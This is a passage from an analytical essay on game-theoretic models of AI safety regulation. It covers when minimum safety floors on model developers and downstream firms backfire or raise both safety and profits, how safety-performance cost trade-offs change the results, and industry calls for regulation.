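With θ_D at 0.5, the product is as safe as it was before, but the downstream firm now does four fifths of the safety work. Its safety spending rises from 0.0625 to 0.16, while the developer's falls to 0.01. Together they spend 0.17 on a level of safety that used to cost them 0.125. The paper doesn't count this as backfiring, because safety has not fallen. But the rule has achieved nothing for the public, and it has transferred profit from the downstream firm to the developer and wasted some of it.

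A report on whether each firm complied would look the same in all three cases, and this kind of report is realistic. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) criticises the EU AI Act for specifying governance processes in such detail that compliance tends to become a yes-or-no checklist. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues more generally that firms respond to risk-based rules by reducing their formal exposure, sometimes by moving risk to downstream users or intermediaries, so a rule can appear successful while harm returns elsewhere. Neither paper tests the game, but both describe why a regulator might miss the second or third outcome.

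The regulator would learn more from measured safety levels than from a yes or no. In the first case, both firms would be well above their floors. In this model that is a reliable good sign, because the floors can backfire only when the downstream firm complies minimally.

The other two cases are harder to tell apart, because in both the regulator would find the developer exactly at θ_G and the product exactly at θ_D. Floors set well above existing practice produce the same pattern, but they make the product safer. So exact compliance by both firms can accompany a gain, a loss or no change in safety, and the regulator can tell which only by knowing how safe the product would have been without the rule.

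### The computer simulations

Laufer and colleagues also looked for backfiring by solving the game on a computer for many combinations of floors. These simulations include performance as well as safety. They assume that the two firms have identical costs, that the market pays equally for both attributes, and that work on one attribute does not affect the cost of work on the other.

The first search holds the revenue split at one half and varies the floors in steps of 0.005, with θ_D ranging from θ_G to 2.5, which gives 105,651 pairs. (The paper gives 1.25 as the highest developer floor, but the printed total matches a maximum of 1.5. The difference does not affect weak floors.) The search finds a region of non-zero floors where the product is less safe than with no regulation, and another region where both firms earn more.

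The formula derived above should locate the first region, because performance drops out of the developer's comparison when the two attributes don't interact. About 820 pairs of floors on the grid satisfy the formula, less than 1 per cent of the total, but most of the grid consists of floors far above what the firms would do on their own. Among the pairs that both firms already satisfy, about two ninths backfire and the rest change nothing. Neither proportion is the probability that an actual law will backfire, since legislators don't choose floors at random.

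The second search lets the revenue share vary. It combines 13 developer floors between 0 and 1.2 with 51 product floors between 0 and 2.5. Excluding pairs whose product floor is below the developer floor leaves 507. Solving each of these at 98 revenue shares between 0.01 and 0.99 gives the 49,686 games mentioned earlier. For each pair, the researchers then picked the share the firms would agree on under each of the three bargaining rules.

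Backfiring appeared under all three rules, in weak regimes where θ_D is just below the unregulated level. The caption prints the symbol for the developer's own unregulated contribution, but the intended level is presumably that of the finished product, since a product floor just below 0.25 would change nothing in this example. The paper describes the backfiring cases as confined to a narrow set of values, with modest effects on safety, and finds that both firms profit from a wider set of floors.

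This grid is too coarse to measure how narrow the set is. Its only product floors strictly between 0.375 and 0.5 are 0.40 and 0.45. At an even split, the formula predicts backfiring at four of the 507 pairs, those that combine a developer floor of 0 or 0.1 with one of these two product floors. The worked case above, with floors of 0.2 and 0.46, falls between the grid points. The search therefore gives little information about how often bargaining would prevent backfiring.

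The result also depends on the structure of the game. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a downstream requirement does not reduce total safety investment.

### What a regulator would need to know

In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer suggests asking of any proposed AI rule whom it targets and how other companies will respond. A full answer includes whether the rule meets the backfiring condition. To check that, the regulator would need to know four things that a compliance audit does not provide: what the developer contributes without a rule, how safe the finished product would then be, how the firms divide the revenue, and what safety work costs the developer.

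Some of this information is also hard to recover later, because a developer that knows a floor is coming adjusts its behavior in response. The firms' current practice then no longer shows what they would do unregulated. A regulator would have to measure safety before announcing the rule, or find comparable products that the rule doesn't cover. Laufer and colleagues argue for using a model partly because they consider it prohibitive to test every regulatory alternative empirically. Even a rough baseline could be useful. A regulator that knew only how much safety the downstream firm usually adds could keep the gap between the floors smaller than that amount, which is enough to rule out backfiring in this game.

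Any baseline would need updating, because safety work can become cheaper. Suppose the regulator sets floors of 0.3 for the developer and 0.6 for the deployer, which would otherwise stop at 0.25 and 0.5. These floors are above existing practice and raise the product's safety to 0.6. Later, new methods halve the developer's cost of safety work (c0 = 1/2). Without the rule, the developer would now contribute 0.5 and the product would reach 0.75. With the rule, the developer earns 0.255 by staying at its floor of 0.3 and only 0.25 by moving up to 0.5, so it stays at 0.3 and the product's safety remains 0.6.

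The product's safety remains at 0.6, and both firms still comply as they did when the law was new. But the floors have become weak without anyone changing them, and the product is now 20 per cent less safe than it would be if the regulator repealed them. The regulator could also fix this by raising the developer's floor from 0.30 to 0.32. The cut would then be unprofitable, and the developer would choose 0.5.

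## When floors on both firms raise safety and profits

In the running example, both firms would earn more if each contributed 0.5 to safety instead of 0.25, but they would not keep a promise to do so. Floors on both firms can make that promise binding.

### Why a promise fails

Suppose the developer keeps the agreement and delivers a model with safety 0.5. If the downstream firm adds the promised 0.5, it earns 0.25. If it adds only its usual 0.25, the product reaches 0.75, and the firm collects 0.375, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.3125. The developer has spent 0.25, so it keeps only 0.125, less than it would have earned with no agreement. It can foresee this, so it contributes only 0.25. Laufer and colleagues note in their June revision that the developer therefore breaks the agreement before the downstream firm can.

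They compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stayed silent. The example's numbers fit the comparison exactly. In each cell, the developer's profit comes first:

| | Downstream firm adds 0.5 | Downstream firm adds 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer contributes 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.125 and 0.3125 |
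| Developer contributes 0.25 | 0.3125 and 0.125 | 0.1875 and 0.1875 |

Each firm earns 0.0625 more by contributing 0.25, whatever its partner does. Unlike the suspects in the prisoner's dilemma, who choose at the same time, the downstream firm sees the model before it decides. But a generous contribution from the developer gives the downstream firm no reason to be generous in return, because its best addition is 0.25 however safe the model is.

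Binding only one firm doesn't solve the problem. A floor of 0.5 on the developer alone produces the top right cell, where the developer is worse off than with no rule. A floor of 1 on the product alone leaves the downstream firm with no profit. Setting both floors together, θ_G at 0.5 and θ_D at 1, produces the top left cell. The law then works as a commitment device, binding a firm to a promise it would otherwise break when its turn comes.

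The argument assumes that the firms deal with each other only once. If they expect to build many products together, the developer can threaten to go back to 0.25 permanently after one broken promise. The downstream firm would gain 0.0625 once and then lose 0.0625 on every later product. In the standard analysis of repeated games, it keeps its promise if it values each product's profit at least half as much as the profit on the one before. The threat works only if the developer can tell how much safety work the downstream firm did, which is harder when hundreds of firms build on the same model.

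### Floors slightly above existing practice

Laufer and colleagues proved in the first preprint that, with quadratic costs and any revenue share δ strictly between 0 and 1, some pair of floors leaves both firms better off and the product safer. In terms of the developer's unregulated contribution B0 and the product's unregulated safety B1, and for a small enough ε, these floors are:

θ_G = B0 + ε and θ_D = B1 + 2ε

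The developer has to contribute ε more than it otherwise would. The downstream firm then also has to add ε more, because its usual addition would leave the product ε short of the floor.

The developer receives its share of the revenue on both increases, 2δrε. Its own increase costs it 2c0·B0·ε + c0ε². Since B0 = δr/2c0, the first part of that cost is δrε, so the developer gains

δrε − c0ε²

The same steps give the downstream firm a gain of

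(1 − δ)rε − c1ε²

Without regulation, each firm contributes to safety up to the point where a little more would add as much cost as revenue. A small increase ε in its own contribution therefore lowers its profit only by an amount on the order of ε², while its partner's increase raises its revenue at no cost to it. When ε is small enough, the added revenue exceeds the loss. As with the backfiring theorem, the proof assumes that the market pays something for safety.

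In the example, ε = 0.05 sets the floors at 0.3 and 0.6. Each firm's revenue rises by 0.05 and its cost by 0.0275, so its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.21. The profit gain is largest at ε = 0.25, where the floors are 0.5 and 1. In that case, which is the first preprint's worked example, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises from 3/16 to 1/4. Each firm would be willing to pay up to 1/16 for such a law, so the two firms could fund its inspectors and still be better off if the inspectors cost them less than 1/8 in total.

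When revenue shares are unequal, the firm with the smaller share limits how far the floors can rise. If the developer takes 80 per cent, the downstream firm's gain is 0.2ε − ε², which peaks at ε = 0.1 and falls to zero at 0.2, while the developer would prefer ε = 0.4. Both firms would then want some regulation but disagree about how strict it should be.

### How far the floors can rise

If the firms still split revenue evenly and the developer's floor is half the product floor, the law divides the safety work equally. Each firm's profit is then θ_D/2 − θ_D²/4 for any θ_D from 0.5 to 2.

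| Product floor θ_D | Developer's floor θ_G | Safety of the product | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | Up to 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.234 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1.25 | 0.625 | 1.25 | 0.234 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.1875 |
| 1.75 | 0.875 | 1.75 | 0.109 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Above 2 | Above 1 | No product | 0 |

Both firms prefer regulation to no regulation when θ_D is between 0.5 and 1.5. Between 1.5 and 2, they would prefer no regulation but still make money, so the product stays on sale and is three to four times as safe as it would be without regulation. Above 2, both firms withdraw.

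Above a safety level of 2, no other division of the work or the revenue would make the product viable, because even the cheapest way of reaching that level costs more than the product earns. With quadratic costs, this limit is always twice the level that maximizes joint profit. A firm with other income can stay in the market under a higher floor. When the game includes performance, with the same costs and prices, profits from performance keep the product viable up to a product floor of about 2.3. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, overly strict rules may similarly force the developer out of the market.

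In every row from 0.75 to 2, both firms comply minimally. The developer stops exactly at θ_G, because the downstream firm would otherwise do less, and the downstream firm stops exactly at θ_D. The same behavior made the product less safe under weak floors, but it does harm only when the floor is below what the firms would have done anyway. Since neither firm goes further on its own, all of the improvement depends on where the regulator sets the floors.

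### Uneven floors

The theorem asks both firms for the same increase, and the preprint reports that the floors that benefited both in its simulations fell about equally on the two. Suppose instead that the floors make the developer contribute a more than it would without rules, and the downstream firm b more. The same algebra then gives gains of

- Developer: δr·b − c0·a²
- Downstream firm: (1 − δ)r·a − c1·b²

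Each firm gains from its partner's increase and loses from the square of its own. These formulas do not appear in the papers, but they show why no floor on a single firm can benefit both. With a floor on the developer alone, b is zero and the developer can only lose. With a floor on the product alone, the developer either reduces its effort, so a is negative, or does just enough to keep its partner from leaving, in which case the partner earns nothing.

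The division matters even when it leaves the product's safety unchanged. Here the product floor is 1 throughout, and the firms split revenue evenly:

| Developer's floor θ_G | Downstream firm adds | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
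| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Both firms earn more than 0.1875 only if the developer's floor is between about 0.44 and 0.56. Outside that range, one firm gains at the other's expense. Safety is the same in every row, so a regulator who cares only about safety has no reason to prefer the middle row. The firms do have a reason, and they would probably focus most of their lobbying over such a law on θ_G.

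This region of mutual gain, where both formulas are positive, still covers about 3,300 pairs on the fine grid of floors that Laufer and colleagues simulated. That is roughly four times as many pairs as backfire, but these counts are not evidence about real laws.

Whether both firms gain also depends on how they split revenue. If the developer takes 80 per cent, the floors of 0.5 and 1 that benefited both firms under an even split leave the downstream firm with no profit, compared with 0.09 without rules. The developer has to raise its own contribution to 0.55 to keep the downstream firm in business, but its profit still roughly doubles, from 0.24 to 0.49.

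Bargaining can fix this more easily than it could with a floor on the product alone. When both floors bind, they determine how much each firm invests, so the revenue share affects only how the money is divided. With floors of 0.5 and 1, each firm spends 0.25 and joint profit is 0.5 at any developer share between 25 and 75 per cent. If the firms cut the developer's share from 80 to 60 per cent, the developer earns 0.35 and the downstream firm 0.15, both more than they earned without regulation. In the simulations, there are also floors that benefit both firms under each of the three bargaining rules.

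### What the firms' profits leave out

So far, the case for the law has counted only the firms' profits and left out harm to outsiders. Suppose buyers pay 1 for each unit of safety, as in the example, and each unit also prevents harm to outsiders worth 0.5. The best safety level for everyone together is then 1.5, where the firms earn only what they would earn without a rule. If the benefit to outsiders is 1 per unit, the best level is 2, and the firms earn nothing. If the benefit is more than 1, the firms can't pay for the best level out of revenue, and the government would have to contribute. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* suggests subsidies as one way to lower the cost of safety work.

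Firms' preferred floors are too low whenever outsiders bear some of the harm. An industry may sincerely welcome a product floor of 1 and oppose one of 1.5, and its support for the lower floor doesn't show that the floor is high enough.

The overlap between the firms' interests and the public's also depends on how much buyers pay for safety. If r falls from 1 to 0.2, the safety levels shrink in proportion. The unregulated product has a safety level of 0.1, evenly split floors benefit both firms only up to 0.3, and the firms leave above 0.4 unless they have other income. If buyers pay nothing for safety, no floor benefits the firms. The commitment argument is therefore weakest for harms that customers don't notice or don't suffer themselves, which are among the main reasons for having a regulator.

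A regulator also needs to know the firms' costs to choose the right floors. If safety work costs both firms twice as much as the regulator believes, floors of 0.5 and 1 reduce their profits to zero. If it costs half as much, the firms would have reached those levels anyway, and the floors have no effect. In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer limits the claim to "appropriately calibrated" requirements and says that both firms gained in some of the settings the researchers modeled. Firms know their own costs better than a regulator does, but they have a reason to overstate them, since higher reported costs make a lower floor look reasonable.

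### Why firms may ask for regulation

Firms may want a law that binds them if it raises their profits. The first preprint suggests this could help explain why some companies publicly call for regulation, because the law would guarantee the agreements they would like to make with each other. The June revision still says that both firms would pay for such a commitment, but it drops the suggestion about real companies.

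There have been many such calls recently. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes several from the last days of November 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and government power to block the training or release of a model. OpenAI's co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI business, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

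Amodei's reasoning is close to the commitment argument. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying that only a legal mandate can ensure universal compliance. He had earlier warned of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The leading developers first tried promising to police themselves, in a voluntary accord signed at the White House on 29 September.

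Competing developers can also face a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, and a law that slows all of them removes that risk. This dilemma is different from the game between a developer and the downstream firm that builds on its model. That game has only one developer, so it cannot show whether rules help rivals keep promises to each other to slow down.

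Where the game makes a prediction, it fits these calls poorly. A developer that cared only about money would ask for floors on both firms or, better still, on its partner alone. But the November proposals mainly concern the developers themselves. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rests much of its case on developers' choices, such as how carefully they train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Rivalry or sincere worry about the technology could explain why a developer would ask for rules aimed mainly at developers, but the game's mechanism doesn't.

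A less flattering explanation is that large developers want rules because smaller competitors could not afford to follow them. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. According to VandeHei and Allen, Sacks argued that the plan would impose fixed costs that large developers can absorb but that are unworkable for the many small custom models businesses use. He also objected to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations, above which safety rules would apply. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his estimate that this is about a hundredth of the computing associated with leading models.

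The timing of Amodei's call for a slowdown gives critics another reason for suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was then ahead in the market and preparing to sell shares to the public. A firm in the lead has more to gain from a rule that slows everyone. Yet Karpf agrees that commercial competition can make the risks worse, and mainly objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

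The game cannot settle this dispute because it has no potential entrants and no fixed cost of compliance. Adding a fixed cost to the example shows how both explanations could be true. The best pair of floors raises each firm's profit by 0.0625. If audits and paperwork cost every firm 0.1 regardless of size, a firm in the example loses 0.0375 overall. A firm with ten times the revenue and ten times the safety costs gains 0.625 from the floors, or 0.525 after paying the same 0.1. The large firm may sincerely want the commitment and also benefit when the small one leaves the market.

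The details of a proposal are better evidence of a firm's motive than the firm's support for it. A developer that mainly wants rules to bind its large rivals should be willing to exempt small firms or have the government pay for their audits, while one that wants fewer competitors should resist both. A low threshold is harder to interpret, since VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that users can download and modify until few safeguards remain.

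## How the trade-off between safety and performance changes the result

So far the two firms have chosen only how safe to make the product. They also choose how well it works, and customers often care more about that. A hospital, for example, buys a summariser mainly because it saves doctors time. In the full model, each firm invests in both performance (α) and safety (β), while the law still sets floors only on safety. The earlier results now depend on whether safety work makes performance work cheaper or more expensive.

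### Costs that interact

The product now earns r_α for each unit of performance and r_β for each unit of safety, and the firms split the total as before. A firm that adds x units of performance and y units of safety pays

c_αα·x² + 2·c_αβ·x·y + c_ββ·y²

Laufer and colleagues arrange these constants in a cost matrix, one for each firm:

| | Performance | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | c_αα | c_αβ |
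| Safety | c_αβ | c_ββ |

The diagonal entries are the costs of working on each attribute alone. The off-diagonal entry, c_αβ, is the interaction term. It is negative when work on one attribute lowers the cost of work on the other, as when a ward trial that looks for missing allergies also finds missing diagnoses. It is zero when the two kinds of work are independent, as the simulations described earlier assume. It is positive when they interfere, as when a filter for doubtful drug doses also blocks correct ones and engineers have to fix the problem.

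The model limits how negative the term can be, because otherwise some combination of work would cost less than nothing.

### When firms invest in both without a rule

A firm puts some money into both attributes if its interaction term is below all three of these limits:

- √(c_αα·c_ββ)
- c_αα·r_β/r_α
- c_ββ·r_α/r_β

If the interaction term is above the first limit, a firm does better by concentrating on either safety or performance. The second limit ensures that safety is worth adding to performance work, and the third ensures that performance is worth adding to safety work. An interaction term that is zero or negative always satisfies all three limits.

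If both diagonal costs are 1, the second limit is the price of safety divided by the price of performance. With an interaction term of 0.5, firms do voluntary safety work only if the market pays more than half as much for safety as for performance.

The second limit can also be written as a condition on what I will call the net price of safety:

r_β − (c_αβ/c_αα)·r_α

A firm that has to add one more unit of safety earns r_β on it. If safety and performance work interfere with each other, the firm does best to cut performance work by c_αβ/c_αα units, and it loses r_α on each unit cut. The net price is therefore r_β − r_α c_αβ/c_αα, which must be positive.

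When both firms have the same cost matrix, this game reduces to the safety-only game. Each firm picks its best level of performance for any given level of safety. Substituting those choices into the profits gives the safety-only profits plus a fixed profit from performance, with the net price in place of r and c_ββ − c_αβ²/c_αα in place of the cost constant. This reduction is not in the papers, but it follows from their cost functions as long as both firms do some performance work.

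Here are the results with diagonal costs and prices of 1, an even revenue split and a floor on the product alone:

| Interaction term | Unregulated safety | Unregulated performance | Product floors that backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 to 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.375 to 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 to 0.33 |

The largest loss of safety is 25 per cent in every row. The interaction changes which floors lower safety, so the same floor can have opposite effects on different products. For example, a floor of 0.4 changes nothing in the first row, lowers safety in the second and raises it in the third.

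A floor that backfires also changes performance. In the last row, a floor of 0.3 lowers safety from 0.33 to 0.30 and raises performance from 0.33 to 0.35, because the firms together do less of the safety work that reduces performance. Customers who notice only performance would think the product had improved. In the first row, a floor that backfires lowers both safety and performance.

The fixed profit from performance can make free-riding slightly worse, because a downstream firm that earns it will tolerate more safety work before it leaves. With independent costs and a developer that takes 99 per cent of the revenue, the largest loss of safety rises from the 35 per cent found earlier to about 41 per cent.

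### The two theorems

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor on the product backfires whenever both firms' interaction terms are below the three limits. This condition only caps how strongly the two kinds of work may interfere with each other.

In both the June 2025 revision and the PNAS article, the theorem sets the floor slightly below β0, the developer's level, instead of β1, the unregulated safety of the finished product. The simulation caption contains the same error. The proof in the June revision correctly uses a floor "arbitrarily close to" β1.

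Suppose the floor is a tiny amount ε below β1. The developer can cut its own safety work by 2ε, which obliges the downstream firm to add ε more than usual. The developer was already at its best level, so the first small cut costs it almost nothing apart from the effect on its partner. The partner's extra work is worth approximately

δ·ε·(r_β − (c_αβ/c_αα)·r_α)

to the developer, where the costs are the downstream firm's. The term in brackets is the net price of safety, so the developer gains whenever that is positive. The June proof arrives at the same condition.

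The second theorem covers safety floors for both firms, set slightly above existing practice, that raise both firms' profits as well as safety. It requires the size of the interaction term, whether positive or negative, to be below the three limits. Laufer and colleagues infer that such floors may not raise profits when safety and performance strongly support each other. The market may then already give the firms enough reason to invest in both, and regulation would only make the product safer.

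I doubt that this exception exists in the model. Each firm's gain from its partner's extra safety work again depends on the net price, which a negative interaction term only increases. For example, if the interaction term is −0.5 and the market pays 1 for performance and 0.3 for safety, the case falls outside the two-sided bound because 0.5 is more than 0.3. Without rules, the developer brings safety to about 0.27 and the product reaches 0.53. Safety floors of about 0.32 and 0.63 raise each firm's profit from 0.348 to 0.366. The lower half of the bound therefore seems necessary for the published proof but not for the result.

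### When the market pays little for safety

A rule can reduce voluntary safety work only if there is some. Laufer and colleagues point out that if the firms would invest only in performance, the unregulated safety level is zero and backfiring is impossible. The price of safety enters their analysis through the limits above, and they give no separate figures for its effect. Solving the game with a performance price of 1 and an even split gives the following:

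| Price of safety | Unregulated safety, independent costs | Floors that backfire | Unregulated safety, interaction term 0.5 | Floors that backfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.375 to 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 to 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.28 to 0.375 | 0.17 | 0.125 to 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.225 to 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.05 to 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.19 to 0.25 | 0 | None |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.04 to 0.05 | 0 | None |

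As the price falls, the range of harmful floors shrinks and moves towards zero. A floor of 0.3 would therefore be harmful in some of the upper rows but beneficial in the lower ones. Interference makes the range disappear at a higher price, because voluntary safety work stops while the market still pays something for it. But wherever the range exists, the worst floor in it still reduces the product's safety by a quarter.

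Complementary costs weaken this protection. With an interaction term of −0.5 and a safety price of only 0.1, the unregulated product still reaches a safety level of 0.4, because the firms do safety work to make performance cheaper. Floors between 0.3 and 0.4 backfire in this case. So a regulator can't assume there is little safety to lose just because customers seem not to care about it.

Including performance also makes it possible to regulate a product whose safety earns nothing. In the safety-only game, firms have no revenue at a zero price, so they can't pay for any floor. When they also earn revenue from performance, and costs are independent, they can use it to pay for a product floor of up to about 0.92. Such a floor can't backfire, but the firms would oppose it because it only costs them money.

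### Which firm does which work

Strong interference gives the two firms a reason to specialise. Suppose the product needs 0.5 of each attribute and each diagonal cost is 1. The firms can each do half of each job, or one can do all the safety work and the other all the performance work. Specialising costs 0.5 in total whatever the interaction term is, because neither firm does both jobs. Sharing both jobs costs 0.25 in total if the term is zero, 0.5 if it is 1 and 0.75 if it is 2.

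In the March 2025 preprint, Laufer and colleagues simulated the game with different interaction terms and found that the division of work depends on which firm the law regulates:

| Who faces a floor | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Neither | Both attributes fall as interference grows, and in the most extreme case the firms invest only in performance |
| Developer only | With very strong interference, the developer supplies safety and the downstream firm supplies performance |
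| Downstream firm only | The developer supplies only performance and the downstream firm brings safety up to the floor |
| Both | Performance falls as interference grows |

The extreme case without rules is partly an artifact of the example. The market pays equally for safety and performance, and they cost the same, so a firm that wants to invest in only one has no reason to prefer either, and the one chosen in the simulation happened to be performance.

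When only the downstream firm faces a floor, the specialisation comes from free-riding, and it reduces performance if safety work and performance work interfere with each other. With an interaction term of 0.5 and a product floor of 0.5, the downstream firm puts so much effort into safety that it adds no performance. The product's safety rises from 0.33 to 0.5, while its performance, which now comes entirely from the developer, falls from 0.33 to 0.25.

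In the simulations with a negative interaction term, the developer invests more than the legal minimum when it alone is regulated, and both firms do when both are regulated. Performance gains then offset part of the cost of safety work. The firms may therefore exceed the minimum anyway, even if it looks demanding when judged by the cost of safety alone.

The interaction term can also differ between the firms, which affects how much the developer free-rides. Suppose safety and performance interfere only in the downstream firm's work, with a term of 0.5, and are independent in the developer's. If the developer pushes safety work onto the downstream firm, that firm does less performance work and the developer loses revenue. The developer therefore keeps half of its voluntary safety work even when it free-rides, and the largest loss of safety is 15 per cent. If the interference is only in the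 developer's work, the developer drops safety altogether and the largest loss is 30 per cent.

For a real product, a regulator could ask whether the developer or the downstream firm finds it harder to make a model both safe and useful. If the developer does, a minimum safety standard that applies only to the downstream firm is more dangerous.

### One developer and three domains

If a developer that sells to several industries cuts its safety work, every product built on its model starts from a lower level of safety. Laufer and colleagues illustrate this with one developer and three domains, using the same product safety floor in each. All three products become less safe when the floor applies only to the downstream firms, and slightly safer when a floor applies only to the developer. Floors on both keep that improvement and further raise the safety of the least safe product.

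In a similar figure in the March preprint, with a product floor of 1.2, only two of the three products become less safe, though the total safety of the three still falls. In the June revision and the PNAS article, all three become less safe.

A small change in the floor can produce either pattern. This example returns to safety alone, with an even split and three downstream firms that don't compete with each other. The market pays 1 for safety in each domain, and all costs are 1 except the third firm's cost of safety work, which is 2. The developer now earns revenue from three products, so without rules it contributes 0.75.

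| Floors | Developer contributes | Safety of products 1 and 2 | Safety of product 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.875 |
| 0.90 on products only | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.85 on products only | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.80 on the developer only | 0.80 | 1.05 | 0.925 |
| 0.80 on the developer, 0.95 on products | 0.80 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

A floor of 0.90 is above the third product's unregulated safety level but below the levels of the other two, so it makes the third product safer and the other two less safe. An inspector who looked only at the third product would conclude that this floor had worked. A floor of 0.85 is below all three unregulated levels and makes all three products less safe.

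The third firm also limits how far the developer can cut. It has the highest costs and would be the first to leave, so the developer supplies just enough safety to keep it in business. Even so, a product floor of about 0.62 lowers the safety of the first two products from 1.00 to 0.62, a loss of 38 per cent, compared with at most 25 per cent when there is a single downstream firm. The developer had been doing three quarters of the safety work on those products, and one cut to the shared model saves it most of that cost.

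## Several competing downstream firms, and a model without backfiring

The three downstream firms in the last example did not compete, but firms that build on the same model often do. Nikita Tsoy of INSAIT, an institute at Sofia University, adds this competition to the game in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, posted in October 2026. Tsoy finds that a weak safety floor never reduces safety investment in this game.

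### The game in four stages

Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that all use a chatbot built on one developer's model. The chatbot lowers their costs, but it may give unqualified legal advice when a customer asks about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation. Both the developer and the agencies can pay for more safety training, which makes such accidents rarer.

1. The developer collects n data points for safety training and trains the model on them.
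2. Each downstream firm bargains with the developer over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm collects k data points of its own and trains its version further.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and the market sets the prices.

Economists call the last stage Cournot competition. A firm whose chatbot causes fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more and its rivals sell less. The developer pays nothing when an accident happens, so it invests in safety only because firms will pay a higher fee for a safer model. Extra safety data never makes the model less useful in this game, so there is no trade-off between safety and performance.

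Effective safety, as each firm experiences it, is

k + n^ρ

The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the developer's data carry over to the firm's own task. An agency's records of real cancellation disputes teach the chatbot more about cancellations than general examples do. If ρ is 0.5, then 100 of the developer's data points are worth 10 of the agency's own, and 10,000 are worth 100. If ρ is 0.9, then 10,000 are worth nearly 4,000. On the other hand, the developer's data help every firm that uses the model, while an agency's data help only that agency. (Strictly, n includes one extra point for the model's safety before any training, which is too small to matter below.)

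### A target that firms fill up to

Each firm weighs accidents against the price of data. Its accident losses are Ab/(k + n^ρ)^β, and its own data cost λ per point. Here b is the penalty for poor training, β is how quickly accidents fall as data accumulate, and A is how much the firm's profit suffers when its costs rise. The firm adds data until the next point would save less than it costs, which gives

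k = max(0, k_m − n^ρ), where k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

So k_m is a target for total safety. Suppose β and λ are both 1 and accident losses are 10,000 divided by effective safety. At a safety level of 50, another data point saves the firm about 4. At 100, it saves about 1, which equals its cost, so the target is 100.

A downstream firm with such a target does less when the developer has done more, so it free-rides on the developer. In the game of Laufer and colleagues, a product floor has the reverse effect and causes the developer to free-ride on the downstream firm.

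Suppose 100 such firms use the model, ρ is 0.5, and the developer also pays 1 per data point:

| Developer's data points | Worth to each firm | Each firm adds | Effective safety | Cost of all safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 625 | 25 | 75 | 100 | 8,125 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 7,500 |
| 6,400 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 8,400 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 14,400 | 120 | 0 | 120 | 14,400 |

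If a regulator raises the developer's floor from 2,500 to 6,400 data points, the product is exactly as safe as before. The developer spends 3,900 more, and the firms together spend 3,000 less. Raising the floor improves safety only above 10,000, when the firms have no more work of their own to cut. At 14,400, safety reaches 120.

### Why the developer does too little

Under the bargaining rule that Tsoy uses, the fee gives the developer a fraction φ of what each firm gains from the model after paying for its accidents and its own safety data. Suppose φ is one half and the fee is a flat subscription.

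The developer then stops at 625 data points. At that level, one more point replaces 0.02 units of each firm's own data, which saves the 100 firms 2 in total. The developer collects half of that saving, which only covers the 1 it pays for the point. The industry as a whole would do best at 2,500 points, where another point saves the firms exactly what it costs the developer.

The firms would gladly pay for those extra points together, but each negotiates alone, after the developer has already spent its money. Tsoy describes this as a collective-action problem. In the example, it wastes 625 without making the product less safe, because the firms make up the difference.

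More customers make the developer's data more valuable. If 1,000 firms with the same stakes use the model, the developer collects about 18,400 data points. These alone bring effective safety to 136, leaving the firms nothing to add.

The developer earns more and invests more in safety when it charges a subscription rather than a fee per token (a small unit of text that a model processes). A per-token fee raises the cost of every sale, so a downstream firm that pays it also loses business to rivals. The firm therefore loses more than the developer collects, which limits what the developer can charge.

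### What competition adds

Competition raises the firms' safety target, so they generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. A firm that has fewer accidents gains partly by taking sales from its competitors. Each firm counts this part of the gain when deciding how much to invest, even though it cancels out when they all reduce accidents.

The effect can be large. In an example with ten firms, the similarity of their products is 0.5, on a scale from 0 (customers never switch) to 1 (the products are identical). If the firms aim for 100, the target that maximizes total industry profit is 50 under Tsoy's formulas. Including the benefit that consumers get from the products raises the best target to about 97, though this still ignores harm to consumers from accidents.

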